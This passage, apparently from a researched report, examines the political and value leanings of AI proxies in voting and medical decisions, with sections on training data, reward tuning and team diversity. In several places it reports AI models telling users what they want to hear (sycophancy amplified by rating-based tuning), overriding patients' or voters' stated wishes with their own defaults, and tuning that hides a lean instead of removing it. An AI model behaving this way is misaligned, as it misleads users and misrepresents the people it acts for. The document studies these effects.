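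The argument for accepting this rests on the five questions where experts agree. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% among the delegates to nearly 100% among the trustees. Across all five questions, agreement with the experts rose from 68% to 87% for Republican profiles and from 79% to 88% for low-income profiles. GPT-4o mini was the exception, agreeing with the experts less often as a trustee. Even if expert agreement is the right standard, the experiment can't show that the trustees reached the experts' answers by reasoning. The models' defaults already matched the experts in 39 of 40 cases, so moving toward the default would have produced the same gain. A better test would check whether trustee votes improve on questions where the default is wrong.

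The voters are also fictional, so there are no real votes to check the delegate figures against. GPT-4o wrote Margaret's biography around the label "Republican", which probably makes her more predictable than a real Republican. The delegates' votes may already reflect some of the default stance, in which case the move to a trustee adds to a skew that the experiment can't measure. The developers have since replaced all four models. The experiment cost about $500 in model fees, so repeating it with current models would be cheap, although using real voters would cost more.

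### When a patient states a preference

A voter's views may be hard to infer from a biography. Doctors often have better information, because a patient can simply say what matters to them. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested how far such a statement moves a model that advises on treatment. The two cases came from notes on patients covered by Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Four models recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive it was, from 1 to 5. Basu then added one of 12 statements, for instance that quality of life mattered more to the patient than length of life, and measured the change:

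sensitivity = |rating with the statement − rating without it| / 4

The largest possible change on the scale is 4 points. Average sensitivity ranged from 0.13 of that maximum for Gemini 3 Pro (about 0.5 points) to 0.27 for DeepSeek-R1 (about 1.1 points). The paper describes this range as 3% to 7% of the maximum, but its formula gives 13% to 27%. Every response acknowledged the patient's values, so a doctor who checked only for that would have found nothing wrong with any of them.

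A small change isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone with chest pain who prefers natural remedies may still need the same tests, and Basu had no independent judgment of how large each change should have been. Comparing the changes with the models' defaults is more informative. Without any stated preference, GPT-5.2 rated its recommendations at 3.5 on average, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro rated theirs at 2.0. That 1.5-point difference is larger than the average effect of a patient's statement on any of the models, so a hospital's choice of software could affect the advice more than what the patient says. This result is preliminary because there were only two cases, each was run once, and the models graded themselves, possibly by different standards.

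The changes didn't always go in the predicted direction either. Basu had predicted a direction for eight of the 12 statements. DeepSeek-R1 moved as predicted every time, but Gemini did so only 62.5% of the time. Basu also tried six changes to GPT-5.2's instructions, using the chest-pain case. Making the model list the patient's values before it reasoned slightly reduced its sensitivity, from 0.167 to 0.146. Two of the other changes made the model score each treatment against several criteria, or disclose its default before and after reading the patient's preferences. Each increased the number of statements with the predicted effect from four out of eight to five, which is too small a gain to rule out chance.

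### Patients who cannot answer

The distinction between delegate and trustee also appears in medical ethics. Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, contrasts substituted judgment with the best-interest standard, which applies when nobody knows the patient's wishes. An AI surrogate that followed this order would act as a delegate for patients whose wishes are well documented and as a trustee for the rest. Ahmad notes that medical records often contain less about the preferences of marginalised patients. The surrogate would therefore rely more on its default stance for these patients, even if it treated everyone's records the same way.

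Relatives' predictions of what a patient would want are rarely right more than 68% of the time, according to a 2006 review that Ahmad cites. Relatives are under stress and tend to project their own hopes and fears onto the patient. Supporters of AI surrogates argue that a model could draw on more evidence and spare families some of the burden. Starke and colleagues' models reached 70.6% on resuscitation, but that is only slightly higher and comes from a different study, so the two figures don't establish that models are better. A single model could also make the same mistake in every ward, whereas families' hopes differ, so some of their mistakes would cancel out across a hospital, though each would still harm a patient. Ahmad reports that no hospital yet uses AI surrogates in clinical practice, so there is no record of the mistakes they would make there.

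A patient who once wanted every possible treatment may later prefer comfort, but a model trained on old records would still predict the earlier choice. Ahmad calls this the "frozen self" error and proposes dated updates to a patient's stated values. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust and partly because of different views about the end of life. A model could reproduce the effects of mistrust as if they were preferences, but forcing equal rates on every group could erase real differences in what patients want. Predicting one person's choice also assumes that the individual decides alone, whereas in Confucian traditions the family often decides together. Ahmad suggests that a surrogate there might help relatives reach an agreement instead.

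Ahmad also argues that mistakes about resuscitation shouldn't count equally. Wrongly withholding it is irreversible, while doctors and relatives can review a decision to continue treatment. A developer could build this in by treating a wrongful do-not-resuscitate order as k times as bad as an unwanted resuscitation. If p is the probability that the patient would refuse resuscitation, the surrogate should recommend the order only when p is greater than k(1 − p), which means

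p > k / (1 + k)

With k = 4, the threshold is 80%. If 100 patients each have a 70% chance of refusing, the surrogate would recommend resuscitating all of them, against the wishes of about 70. The developer chose this large skew on purpose. Many people would defend it, but it makes the surrogate partly a trustee, and the developer, not the patient, sets k.

### Who writes the instructions

In shareholder voting, the models' default stance tends to favour environmental and social goals. Li and Yu (2025), in *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models*, gave ten models from several developers two surveys that professional and small investors had already answered. (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance issues.) For the first survey, they told each model to answer as a portfolio manager but didn't describe a particular one. The models rated environmental and social issues as more important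 to a company's finances than real managers did, at 2.84 against 2.29 on a scale from 0 to 4. A third of the managers refused to give up any return for these issues, but none of the models took that position. When asked why they would hold ESG investments, the models mostly chose "it is the right thing to do", while small investors most often said they had no specific reason.

The models also agreed with one another far more than the investors did. Li and Yu set the randomness low, so one model's repeated answers should be similar, but models from different companies and countries also agreed. The Columbia twins' preference for sustainable employers therefore seems less like a peculiarity of one model and more likely to carry over to shareholder votes.

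Detailed instructions can override much of a model's default. The political scientist Andy Hall found this in *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, when he had Claude imitate ISS, one of the two firms that dominate advice on shareholder votes. ISS's principles include accountable boards, pay that follows performance, and openness about environmental and social risks.

The model agreed with ISS on over 90% of the 35 proposals, which shows that it can follow a voting policy, but the score probably overstates how well. Hall settled on the wording by comparing the results with ISS's actual positions, and a fair test would use proposals he hadn't used for that. He also gives no baseline. If ISS had opposed 28 of the 35, a rule that opposed everything would have scored 80%.

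One of the small wording changes that moved the agreement rate was emphasising "long-term shareholder value" instead of "stakeholder accountability". Hall concludes that some of the ideology "simply moves into the prompting phase". Like ISS, the model first opposed a proposal that Disney report on its diversity programmes, but it switched to support when Hall added a section to the proposal saying that major asset managers backed the idea. The model with ISS's principles was still much harder to sway than one without them, so detailed instructions seem to offer some protection. Hall recommends that voting tools warn users when a small change in wording would reverse the advice.

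A much larger experiment found the same weakness in models that represented nobody. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models on a voting dilemma between individual and group interests, 20 times in each of two logically equivalent wordings. The models chose the cooperative option 4.3% of the time when the wording stressed the risk to the individual and 68.8% of the time when it stressed cooperation. A model's default stance therefore depends partly on how the question is worded, and a developer who measures and corrects for it with one wording could find a different default when a real ballot uses another.

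JPMorgan describes Proxy IQ more modestly than much of the commentary does. Hall wrote that the bank had "mass-deployed AI voting" for $7 trillion in assets, and Braswell summarised press reports that the system recommended votes to portfolio managers. The bank's memo to clients, quoted by Banking Dive, said that advanced AI had removed the need for outside data collection and voting recommendations in the United States. In *Letter to Shareholders*, Erdoes (2026), who heads the bank's asset and wealth management business, calls the system "Proxy Voting powered by SpectrumIQ" and says it has been fully in place for American votes since 1 April 2026. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026) says the AI helps to assess company filings, aggregate data and summarise research for the staff who make the decisions.

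Those staff also have written rules. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026) set the vote on many routine matters, which leaves a model little room to impose a default. Staff can override the guidelines, and different investment teams may vote differently on the same proposal. But the staff judge executive pay and environmental and social proposals case by case, and for American companies they now use only in-house research. A summary that gives more space to climate risk than to cost could influence such a vote without recommending anything.

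Li and Yu found some evidence that this happens elsewhere in finance. They examined more than 36,000 stock analysts' reports from 2023 and 2024, using software to detect text written by AI. After analysts began using AI, they became more optimistic about companies with high ESG scores than other analysts were, and slightly less optimistic about those with low scores. The analysts chose when to adopt the tools, so something else may have changed their opinions at the same time. But they were professionals who signed their own reports, and their judgments still moved toward the models' default. JPMorgan's stewardship team had 31 specialists at the end of 2025, and the firm voted on 100,672 proposals that year. Even with help from portfolio managers and fixed rules for routine items, they can't read every filing closely enough to notice what a summary leaves out.

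## How training data and tuning produce a political lean

The models in Li and Yu's study came from different companies and countries, yet they gave similar answers about environmental and social issues. They may have learned from similar text, since most developers start pretraining with pages copied from the web, or their developers may have tuned them in similar ways. If the lean comes from the text, hiring different raters would do little to remove it.

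### What the text contains

Most leading companies keep their training data secret, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes the data used to train its OLMo models. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled that data and the datasets used for two other open models, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They excluded code and mathematics, then had two language models label each English document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral by the standards of American politics.

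| Collection | Stage | Left | Right | Left documents per right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (Pythia) | Pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | Pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3) | Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (OLMo 3) | Late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Example answers (OLMo 3) | Tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
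| Pairs of better and worse answers (OLMo 3) | Tuning | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

More than nine in ten documents were neutral, and most of those had nothing to do with politics. The true imbalance among the rest may be larger than the table shows, because in a test on news articles the labelling correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. In a second check, 80% to 86% of political articles from known news outlets came from left-leaning outlets. These figures are less persuasive than they look, because 74 of the 94 outlets on the list lean left, so a collection that drew equally on all of them would already get 79% of its articles from left-leaning ones.

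The web also contains a lot of government-produced material. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identified 118 million state media articles in FineWeb, a web dataset that several developers use.

Developers filter web pages for quality, which changes whose writing gets through. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 favoured pages that resembled mainstream news and Wikipedia. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) tested it on American high school newspapers and found that it favoured writing from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas, although such factors explained only a small part of the differences in scores. *AboutMe* (2024) found a similar effect on websites whose owners describe themselves. When a developer picks certain text as the standard of quality, the filter favours certain topics, such as news, and therefore the people who write about them.

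The figures for OLMo 3 don't show that filtering pushes the training mix to the left, although one might expect it to because educated city-dwellers in America tend to vote Democratic. Dolmino 3, the more heavily filtered of OLMo 3's two pretraining collections, has a slightly lower ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text than Dolma 3, and the two least curated collections, the Pile and RefinedWeb, have higher ratios than either. The comparison is rough because the collections also differ in age and sources.

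### From slanted text to slanted answers

Ceron and colleagues also compared the models' opinions with their data. For each of eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, they calculated

stance of the data = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

and estimated each model's stance from its answers to 239 statements in many wordings. Across the eight issues, the two stances had an average correlation of 0.88.

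This is weaker evidence than it sounds. In the counts Ceron and colleagues published for the older OLMo 2's main collection, the documents lean left on all eight issues. A model that took the left side of every issue with equal firmness would correlate at 0.93 with those counts, whatever text it had learned from. The four pretraining collections in the table also correlate with one another at 0.96, so a model's answers would probably match another model's data about as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues themselves call the link an association, not a cause.

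To show that training text causes a political lean, researchers have to change the text and see whether the model's answers change. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) did this in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, using RoBERTa and GPT-2, two models that are tiny by today's standards. They continued each model's pretraining on six collections of text, with left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning collections from both news sites and Reddit. They then scored the models' responses to the 62 statements of the political compass test, which gives an economic and a social score between −10 and 10.

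Training on partisan text generally shifted the models toward that text's political lean. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, news moved RoBERTa's social score by 0.64 and Reddit by 1.60. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the model to the extremes.

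The shifts affected how the models classified hate speech and misinformation. Feng and colleagues trained the RoBERTa versions to detect hate speech, and their overall accuracy stayed between 88.3% and 88.8%, but their errors differed by the group targeted. The version with left-leaning Reddit text scored 89.8% on hate speech against Black people and 85.1% on hate speech against white people, compared with 88.0% and 86.9% for the version with right-leaning Reddit text. Left-leaning models were also stricter about misinformation from right-leaning media, and vice versa. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed both patterns.

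*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment, using text that developers really do collect. The researchers found material scripted by the Chinese state in training collections, then gave an open model additional pretraining on such material. From this and their other studies, they conclude that governments already influence models' output through the training data. Another of the studies, a comparison across countries, found that models were more favourable to governments when responding in the languages of countries with less press freedom. That finding is only a correlation, but such an effect would matter to a voter whose proxy works in one of those languages.

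### How ratings become a lean

Many developers tune a model on example answers first and on ratings second. Raters pick the better of two answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts their picks. The usual formula is

chance that raters pick A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If raters pick the left-leaning answer over the right-leaning one 55% of the time, the gap between the two scores is ln(55/45), or about 0.2. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that it produces answers with higher scores without straying too far from how it answered before. In theory, the best solution multiplies the old probability of each answer by e^(β × score) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The number β is larger the harder the training pushes for high scores. With only two kinds of answer, this gives

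odds after tuning = odds before tuning × [p / (1 − p)]^β

where the odds are those of a left-leaning answer and p is the share of comparisons it wins.

Suppose the untuned model leans left half the time and p is 55%. With β = 1, the tuned model leans left 55% of the time, just as the raters do. With β = 5 it leans left 73% of the time, and with β = 10 it does so 88% of the time. Who the raters are therefore matters even when their average preference is slight, because tuning can turn it into a strong lean in the model.

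Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this mathematics to explain sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the technical name for tuning on ratings.) Their result applies to any trait that goes with higher scores, even one the raters don't care about. If raters like a gentle tone and left-leaning answers happen to be gentler, tuning makes left-leaning answers more common. The reward model may add to this effect, since *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) suggests that it can turn a modest pattern in the ratings into a stronger preference. But this kind of tuning can only amplify a tendency that the untuned model already has, so ratings could not make right-leaning answers more common in a model that never wrote them.

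Ordinary ratings seem to contain little political lean to amplify. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used 550 questions on 11 contested topics to track Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through tuning, and found that the example answers caused most of the change in the models' stances. Training on WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5, made a small Llama model 38 percentage points more likely to stay neutral about immigration. Training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, made the same model 15 points more likely to support it. Both sets are meant to teach a model to follow instructions, but 72% of the relevant answers in WildChat were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

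Training on ratings changed the stances much less, because the better and worse answers in two popular datasets differed mainly in style. Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal, though one method raised support on climate questions by 27 points. When they created pairs of answers that took opposite sides, one common method raised support for immigration by 53 points. Another method hardly changed that support because it kept the model close to its earlier answers.

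Few of OLMo 3's example answers are political, but the left-leaning ones outnumber the right-leaning ones six to one, which fits this account. WildChat may also help explain why models from different companies have similar political leans, because a developer who trains on another company's chatbot conversations copies some of that chatbot's tuning along with its skills.

### The same models before and after tuning

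In an early comparison, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 questions from American opinion polls to nine models and compared the answers with those of 60 social groups. Their score reaches 1 when a model spreads its probability over the options exactly as the group spreads its answers. These are the results for two OpenAI models, one untuned and one tuned on ratings:

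| Model | Conservatives | Liberals | Income under $30,000 | Income of $100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (untuned) | 0.773 | 0.774 | 0.801 | 0.777 |
| text-davinci-003 (tuned) | 0.683 | 0.721 | 0.692 | 0.708 |

OpenAI's untuned model matched liberals and conservatives equally well and poorer people slightly better than richer ones. Its tuned model was closer to liberals and the well-off. The tuned model matched both liberals and conservatives less well than the untuned one did, but the drop was smaller for liberals. One reason for the drop is that the tuned model usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, and no real group is that uniform. A tuned model from AI21 Labs stayed close to that company's untuned models, so the result depends on how a company does its tuning. The companies had published only partial descriptions of their models, and the two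 OpenAI models may have differed in ways other than tuning.

Later studies compared tuned and untuned versions of the same model. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) tested how well such pairs predicted people's perspectives, and found that tuning increased skew while sharply reducing noise. The effect on accuracy depends on how many answers go into the average:

mean squared error = skew² + noise² / k

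where noise is the standard deviation of a single answer and k is the number of independent answers. As an invented example, give an untuned model a skew of 5 points and noise of 20, and a tuned model a skew of 10 and noise of 3. For a single answer, the tuned model's error is much smaller (109 against 425). For an average of 100 answers it is over three times as large (100 against 29). The tuned models in the study were indeed more accurate on single answers. A company that tests its proxy one answer at a time could therefore choose the version that does more damage in a mass vote.

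Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, studied models' attitudes to countries instead of political parties. They gave seven open models from American, French and Chinese developers short accounts of international incidents, such as one country shooting down another's military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was roughly neutral about China before tuning, but afterwards the odds that it would side with China were about 18 to 1. Six of the seven models moved in the direction associated with their developer's country or region.

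The experiment doesn't fully support the paper's title. If each model had moved in a random direction, a split at least this uneven would occur one time in eight, and only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. Bladon and Bent also concede that an untuned model may have a preference that multiple-choice questions don't reveal. That would reconcile their result with Waight and colleagues' evidence that state media in pretraining matters. The comparison also covers everything that happened after pretraining, so the effect attributed to "the humans" could come from the example answers as easily as from the raters.

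### Raters, text or facts

A tuned model's political lean could come from the raters' politics, from the training text, or from factual questions that divide the parties. If one party rejects the scientific consensus on a subject, a model that learns the consensus will disagree with that party more often.

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favour left-leaning statements even when they are not trained on people's ratings. The team used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. Three existing reward models, trained on ordinary ratings, gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The team then trained new reward models from three sizes of Pythia only to score true statements above false ones, using four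 sets of statements about science, everyday facts and similar matters. These models still favoured the left-leaning statements in 11 of 12 cases.

Political material made up about 2% of one training set and less than 1% of the others, and the team had removed what they found. They also checked whether false and right-leaning statements shared similar wording, such as more frequent use of "not". A simple model that used only short sequences of words reproduced the lean for only one of the four sets.

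A left lean therefore doesn't require politically slanted raters, though they could still add to one. The results by topic also suggest that facts don't fully explain the lean. If they did, the lean should be largest where science bears directly on the dispute. The models trained on truth scored left-leaning statements about 0.07 points higher on climate change but 0.23 higher on labour unions, a dispute mostly about interests and values. On taxes and the death penalty, the right-leaning statements scored higher. Climate change did produce one of the largest leans in the three existing reward models, but so did animal rights.

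The lean could instead come from slanted training text. Pythia was trained on the Pile, which had the most left-leaning mix of the four pretraining collections, and it may have learned to associate reliable sources with certain political views. Fulay and colleagues did not settle on a cause. GPT-3.5 may also have written more careful statements for one side, which would bias the test itself.

Better experiments would change one factor at a time. A developer could tune one copy of a model on the judgments of left-wing raters and another on those of right-wing raters. If the raters' politics matter, each copy should lean toward its raters' views. A developer could also train two models on text with different political balances, then tune them identically. To test the role of facts, a developer could tune one copy of a model on true statements that are awkward for the left and another on true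 statements that are awkward for the right.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to the second of these. They trained reward models on identical ratings, starting from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The Llama versions gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement and freedom, and the Gemma versions to words about love and friendship. The same difference was present in the untuned models, and it persisted as the researchers added ratings. This shows that a reward model's scores reflect the text it first learned from as well as the raters' choices, although the difference here isn't between left and right.

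### Why group labels produce stereotypes

A label such as "Republican" gives a model little information about a person beyond what people with that label usually say. Suppose 60% of a group supports a policy and the model has no other information about the members. If it answers yes for everyone, it is right about 60% of them. If it answers yes for a random 60% and no for the rest, it matches the group's overall level of support but is right about only 52% of the individuals (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Training that rewards each correct answer separately therefore favours the stereotype, even though the resulting errors, 40 per 100 people, all overstate support.

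Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003's answers resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates, without the disagreement inside those groups. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Telling models to answer as a member of a particular group usually made their answers match that group's views slightly better, but models that had matched some groups better than others still did.

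The digital twins drifted toward their group's typical answers even when given hundreds of the person's own answers. Stereotyped associations may be hard to remove because they form early in training. In three families of open models, *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) found that tuning slightly changed the strength of stereotyped preferences but left their relative order, and the parts of the model that produce them, largely as they were after pretraining. A developer could therefore remove a party-political lean through tuning and still have a proxy that stereotypes women or older people.

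### Which stage matters most

The evidence points most strongly to tuning, and within tuning, more to example answers than to ratings. Tuning produced the largest changes in the matched comparisons, and it makes a model's answers firmer and more uniform. But pretraining probably sets the direction of the lean on many domestic issues. Before tuning, OLMo 3 already leaned the same way as it did afterwards, but more weakly, and it had no clear stance on two of the eight issues.

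This conclusion is less secure for the leading commercial models. The controlled comparisons used small open models, mostly with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Outsiders can't repeat them on models whose developers release neither the training data nor the untuned version, so they can only test the finished model. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models in role-played political scenarios from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal), and seven fell between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, averaged −7.8, which was not statistically different from zero. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) also found a left-libertarian tendency in larger tuned models, but warns against assuming that every version has a stable ideology.

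*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that tuning a model to behave well must make it lean left. Grok's average score, which was near zero, is some evidence against this. If Grok learned from much the same web text as its competitors, its score also suggests that a developer's choices after pretraining can offset the lean in the text. However, Grok's answers varied almost four times as much from scenario to scenario as most other models' did, so its individual answers were not necessarily balanced.

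Some recent tuning may hide a model's political lean instead of removing it. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) found that tuning raised the share of neutral answers from 3% to 22% in a Gemma model, from 0% to 11% in a Llama model and from 5% to 16% in a Qwen model. The lean may reappear in a proxy that has to vote yes or no, because it can't decline to take sides as a chatbot can.

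## Whether diverse engineering teams build less biased systems

If a model's bias comes from its training data and tuning, a more diverse group of engineers might make better choices about both. Several official bodies recommend diverse teams partly for this reason. *Diverse Team*, a guidance page from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, makes the boldest claim, stating in its summary that a diverse team "can effectively eliminate bias". CSIRO reasons that people produce the training data and developers write the code, so both can carry human biases into the system. Later, the page says only that diverse teams can reduce bias, and it warns that they may also have misunderstandings and conflict. Its examples include diversity programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta, but it gives no evidence that these programmes made the companies' products less biased.

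Article 95 of the EU AI Act tells the EU's AI Office and national governments to help companies draw up voluntary codes of conduct, which may cover "inclusive and diverse development teams". One of the Act's introductory recitals also mentions gender balance. The codes should have clear objectives and indicators of progress, but the Act doesn't specify whether to measure the make-up of the team or the errors of the product. A company could therefore meet a target for team diversity without reducing its product's errors.

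Article 95 has applied since 2 August 2026. Amendments to the AI Act came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. In Article 95, they change only the last paragraph, which asks officials to consider the needs of smaller companies, so the passage on diverse teams is unchanged (Council of the EU, 2026).

NIST, the American standards agency, is more cautious about what diverse teams can do. Its *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of its voluntary guidance on managing AI risks, suggests that a diverse team shares its assumptions more openly, which creates "opportunities to surface problems". It counts differences in discipline and experience as diversity, along with demographic ones. This advice may not last, because the White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, according to a notice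 on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), and NIST is now revising the document.

### How a team could make a difference

Engineers make several decisions that could affect a proxy's skew. They choose the training data, including whose writing is good enough to use. They set the requirements, such as whether the proxy should be a delegate or a trustee. They design the tests, and at any stage one of them may notice a harm nobody had planned to look for. An engineer who voted for the Dutch Christian Democrats, for example, might have tested their own party first and found that the chatbots almost never recommended it.

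A diverse team could also help even if none of its members is less biased than other engineers. If engineers make different mistakes, combining the models they build separately can cancel some of the errors.

Some proxy developers can't make all these decisions. A company that builds a voting assistant on top of Claude or ChatGPT has no say in what the model learned in pretraining and little in how Anthropic or OpenAI tuned it. It can still decide what to ask each voter, write the model's instructions and test the results. The team's make-up could affect these choices, but the team starts with whatever lean the model already has.

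### An experiment with 400 engineers

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial. In *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues at Columbia University had about 400 machine learning engineers each write a program to predict adults' scores on a maths test from the kind of biographical facts that appear in a job application. Each engineer then applied their program to the same 20,000 people, who weren't in the training data. This produced 8.2 million predictions, which the researchers compared with the people's real scores from an international survey of adult skills.

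About 80% of the engineers were students on a university machine learning course, for whom the task was graded homework. The others were freelancers with almost four years' experience on average. The researchers randomly divided them all into four groups:

- The control group received biased training data. According to the trial's registration by Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019), the sample contained people who fitted stereotypes about who is good at maths, to the disadvantage of women.
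- The representative-data group received a sample without this problem.
- The reminder group received the biased data and a short warning about the possibility of bias.
- The guidance group received the biased data, the warning and a plain-language paper on how to correct for an unrepresentative sample.

The researchers also varied the rewards within each group. Some students needed higher accuracy to pass than others, and some earned more extra credit for doing better. Freelancers competed for prizes and bonuses.

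An invented example shows how a sample can bias a program even if its author has no prejudice. Suppose half of all women score 300 on the test and half score 200, for an average of 250, and the same is true of men. The training sample includes a fair selection of men, but only 25% of the high-scoring women and 75% of the low-scoring ones. The average woman in the sample then scores

0.25 × 300 + 0.75 × 200 = 225

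An engineer whose program fits this sample perfectly will underestimate women by 25 points on average. The standard correction gives each person in the sample a weight:

weight = 1 / chance of entering the sample

High-scoring women get a weight of 4 and low-scoring women a weight of 1.33, which restores the average of 250. To set these weights, an engineer has to know or estimate who is missing. That may be feasible for a survey of adult skills, but it's much harder for a collection of web text, where few authors state their income or how they vote.

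To measure bias, the researchers included pairs of candidates who were identical except for their gender, and compared the predictions:

gender difference = predicted score as a man − predicted score as a woman

In the invented example, this would be 25 points. A program that ignores gender always scores zero on this test, even if it marks women down indirectly through their occupations, so the real maths scores were an important second check. Anyone who tests a voting proxy by changing "man" to "woman" in a voter's profile would need a similar check against how real men and women vote.

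### Data mattered more than the engineers' identity

Cowgill and colleagues concluded that biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. Engineers who received representative data wrote less biased programs. About a third of that benefit came from the engineers working longer and responding more to the rewards, probably because an extra hour of work achieves more when the data is good.

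The researchers found no evidence that women or minority engineers wrote less biased code. They also found no evidence that engineers did so if they showed little bias on a psychological test of how people associate gender with careers. This casts doubt on the idea that a company can reduce bias by hiring people who are less prejudiced or more likely to suffer from the prejudice, at least once it has chosen its data.

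However, the engineers' errors varied with their demographics, especially gender. The women's programs predicted scores no better than the men's, but they made different errors. Two men's programs were more likely to make similar errors, so averaging their predictions removed less of the error than averaging a man's and a woman's.

This is an advantage, though it may not reduce the bias against women. In the invented example, a man and a woman who both trust the sample will both underestimate women by 25 points, and so will the average of their programs. Averaging cancels errors that differ between men and women, but not a skew that both took from the data.

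VentureBeat reported the result under a misleading headline, *Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias*. According to the article itself, individual engineers were about equally biased. Men's errors resembled one another more than women's did, but that does not mean they were larger. These results give no reason to expect a less biased program if a company replaces one male engineer with a woman.

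The reminder made the programs more accurate, but mainly by reducing variance rather than bias. Mean squared error is skew² + noise², so a program with a skew of 10 points and noise of 20, for example, has an error of 500. If a reminder cuts the noise to 15, the error falls 35% to 325, but the skew is still 10. A company that tracked only overall accuracy would think its bias training had worked, though the result of a mass vote would barely change.

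Engineers who understood the technical guidance wrote less biased programs. But most engineers didn't follow the advice, and the guidance group's programs were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder. The engineers who understood the guidance may have been more skilled to begin with, so their success doesn't prove that it would help everyone who used it. It does suggest that technical knowledge can reduce bias where an engineer's gender or ethnicity makes no visible difference.

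### What the trial leaves open

Supporters of diverse teams can make several fair objections, the most important being that nobody in the experiment worked in a team. The researchers estimated how teams would perform by averaging programs that individuals had written alone. A female engineer therefore could not point out the missing women to a male colleague, and such conversations are one of the main benefits CSIRO and NIST expect.

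The researchers also chose the data, set the task and designed the test, which left the engineers with only the code. If diverse teams help mainly by asking for different data or rejecting a bad requirement, this experiment could not have detected that. The rewards may also have hidden a difference. Everybody was paid or graded for accuracy on a representative group of people, so even an engineer who didn't care about fairness had a reason to correct the sample. Personal concern about bias might matter more in a company that rewards something else, such as finishing quickly.

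Finally, the lack of evidence for a difference doesn't show that there is none. The trial's four-page summary gives no effect sizes or margins of error for these comparisons. About 29% of the engineers were women, roughly 116 people, or 29 in each of the four groups. Only about 5% were Black or Latino, perhaps 20 people, or five in each group. The trial could have missed a moderate difference for these engineers. Most participants were also early in their careers.

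Even with these limits, the result is relevant to AI proxies, because a company that builds a proxy from another company's model is in much the same position as Cowgill and colleagues' control group. It inherits a model trained on data it did not choose, and changing who writes the code around that model seems unlikely to remove its bias. The comparison is closer for delegates than for trustees, because a trustee's decisions can't be checked against anything like the real maths scores. Engineers may therefore disagree about what counts as an error.

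### Student pairs and software requirements

Two newer studies covered the stages that the Columbia trial left out. In *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) had 54 software students work in pairs to set requirements for an imaginary AI system for approving bank loans. Each pair discussed 24 proposed features and gave each a priority from 1 (do not build) to 4 (high priority). The researchers had classified eight features as fair, eight as unfair and eight as neutral. One feature would flag applicants from low-income neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny.

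The researchers paired the students at random and asked about their backgrounds only afterwards. They compared 13 pairs in which at least one student identified as LGBTQIA+ with 14 pairs in which both identified as heterosexual. They had also asked about gender, race, disability and other characteristics, but chose sexual orientation because it split the pairs into two groups of similar size.

| Average per pair | LGBTQ-diverse pairs | Heterosexual pairs |
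|---|---|---|
| Fair features given top priority (out of 8) | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Unfair features given lowest priority (out of 8) | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Total of these correct decisions (out of 16) | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| Errors (out of 16) | 2.15 | 2.29 |

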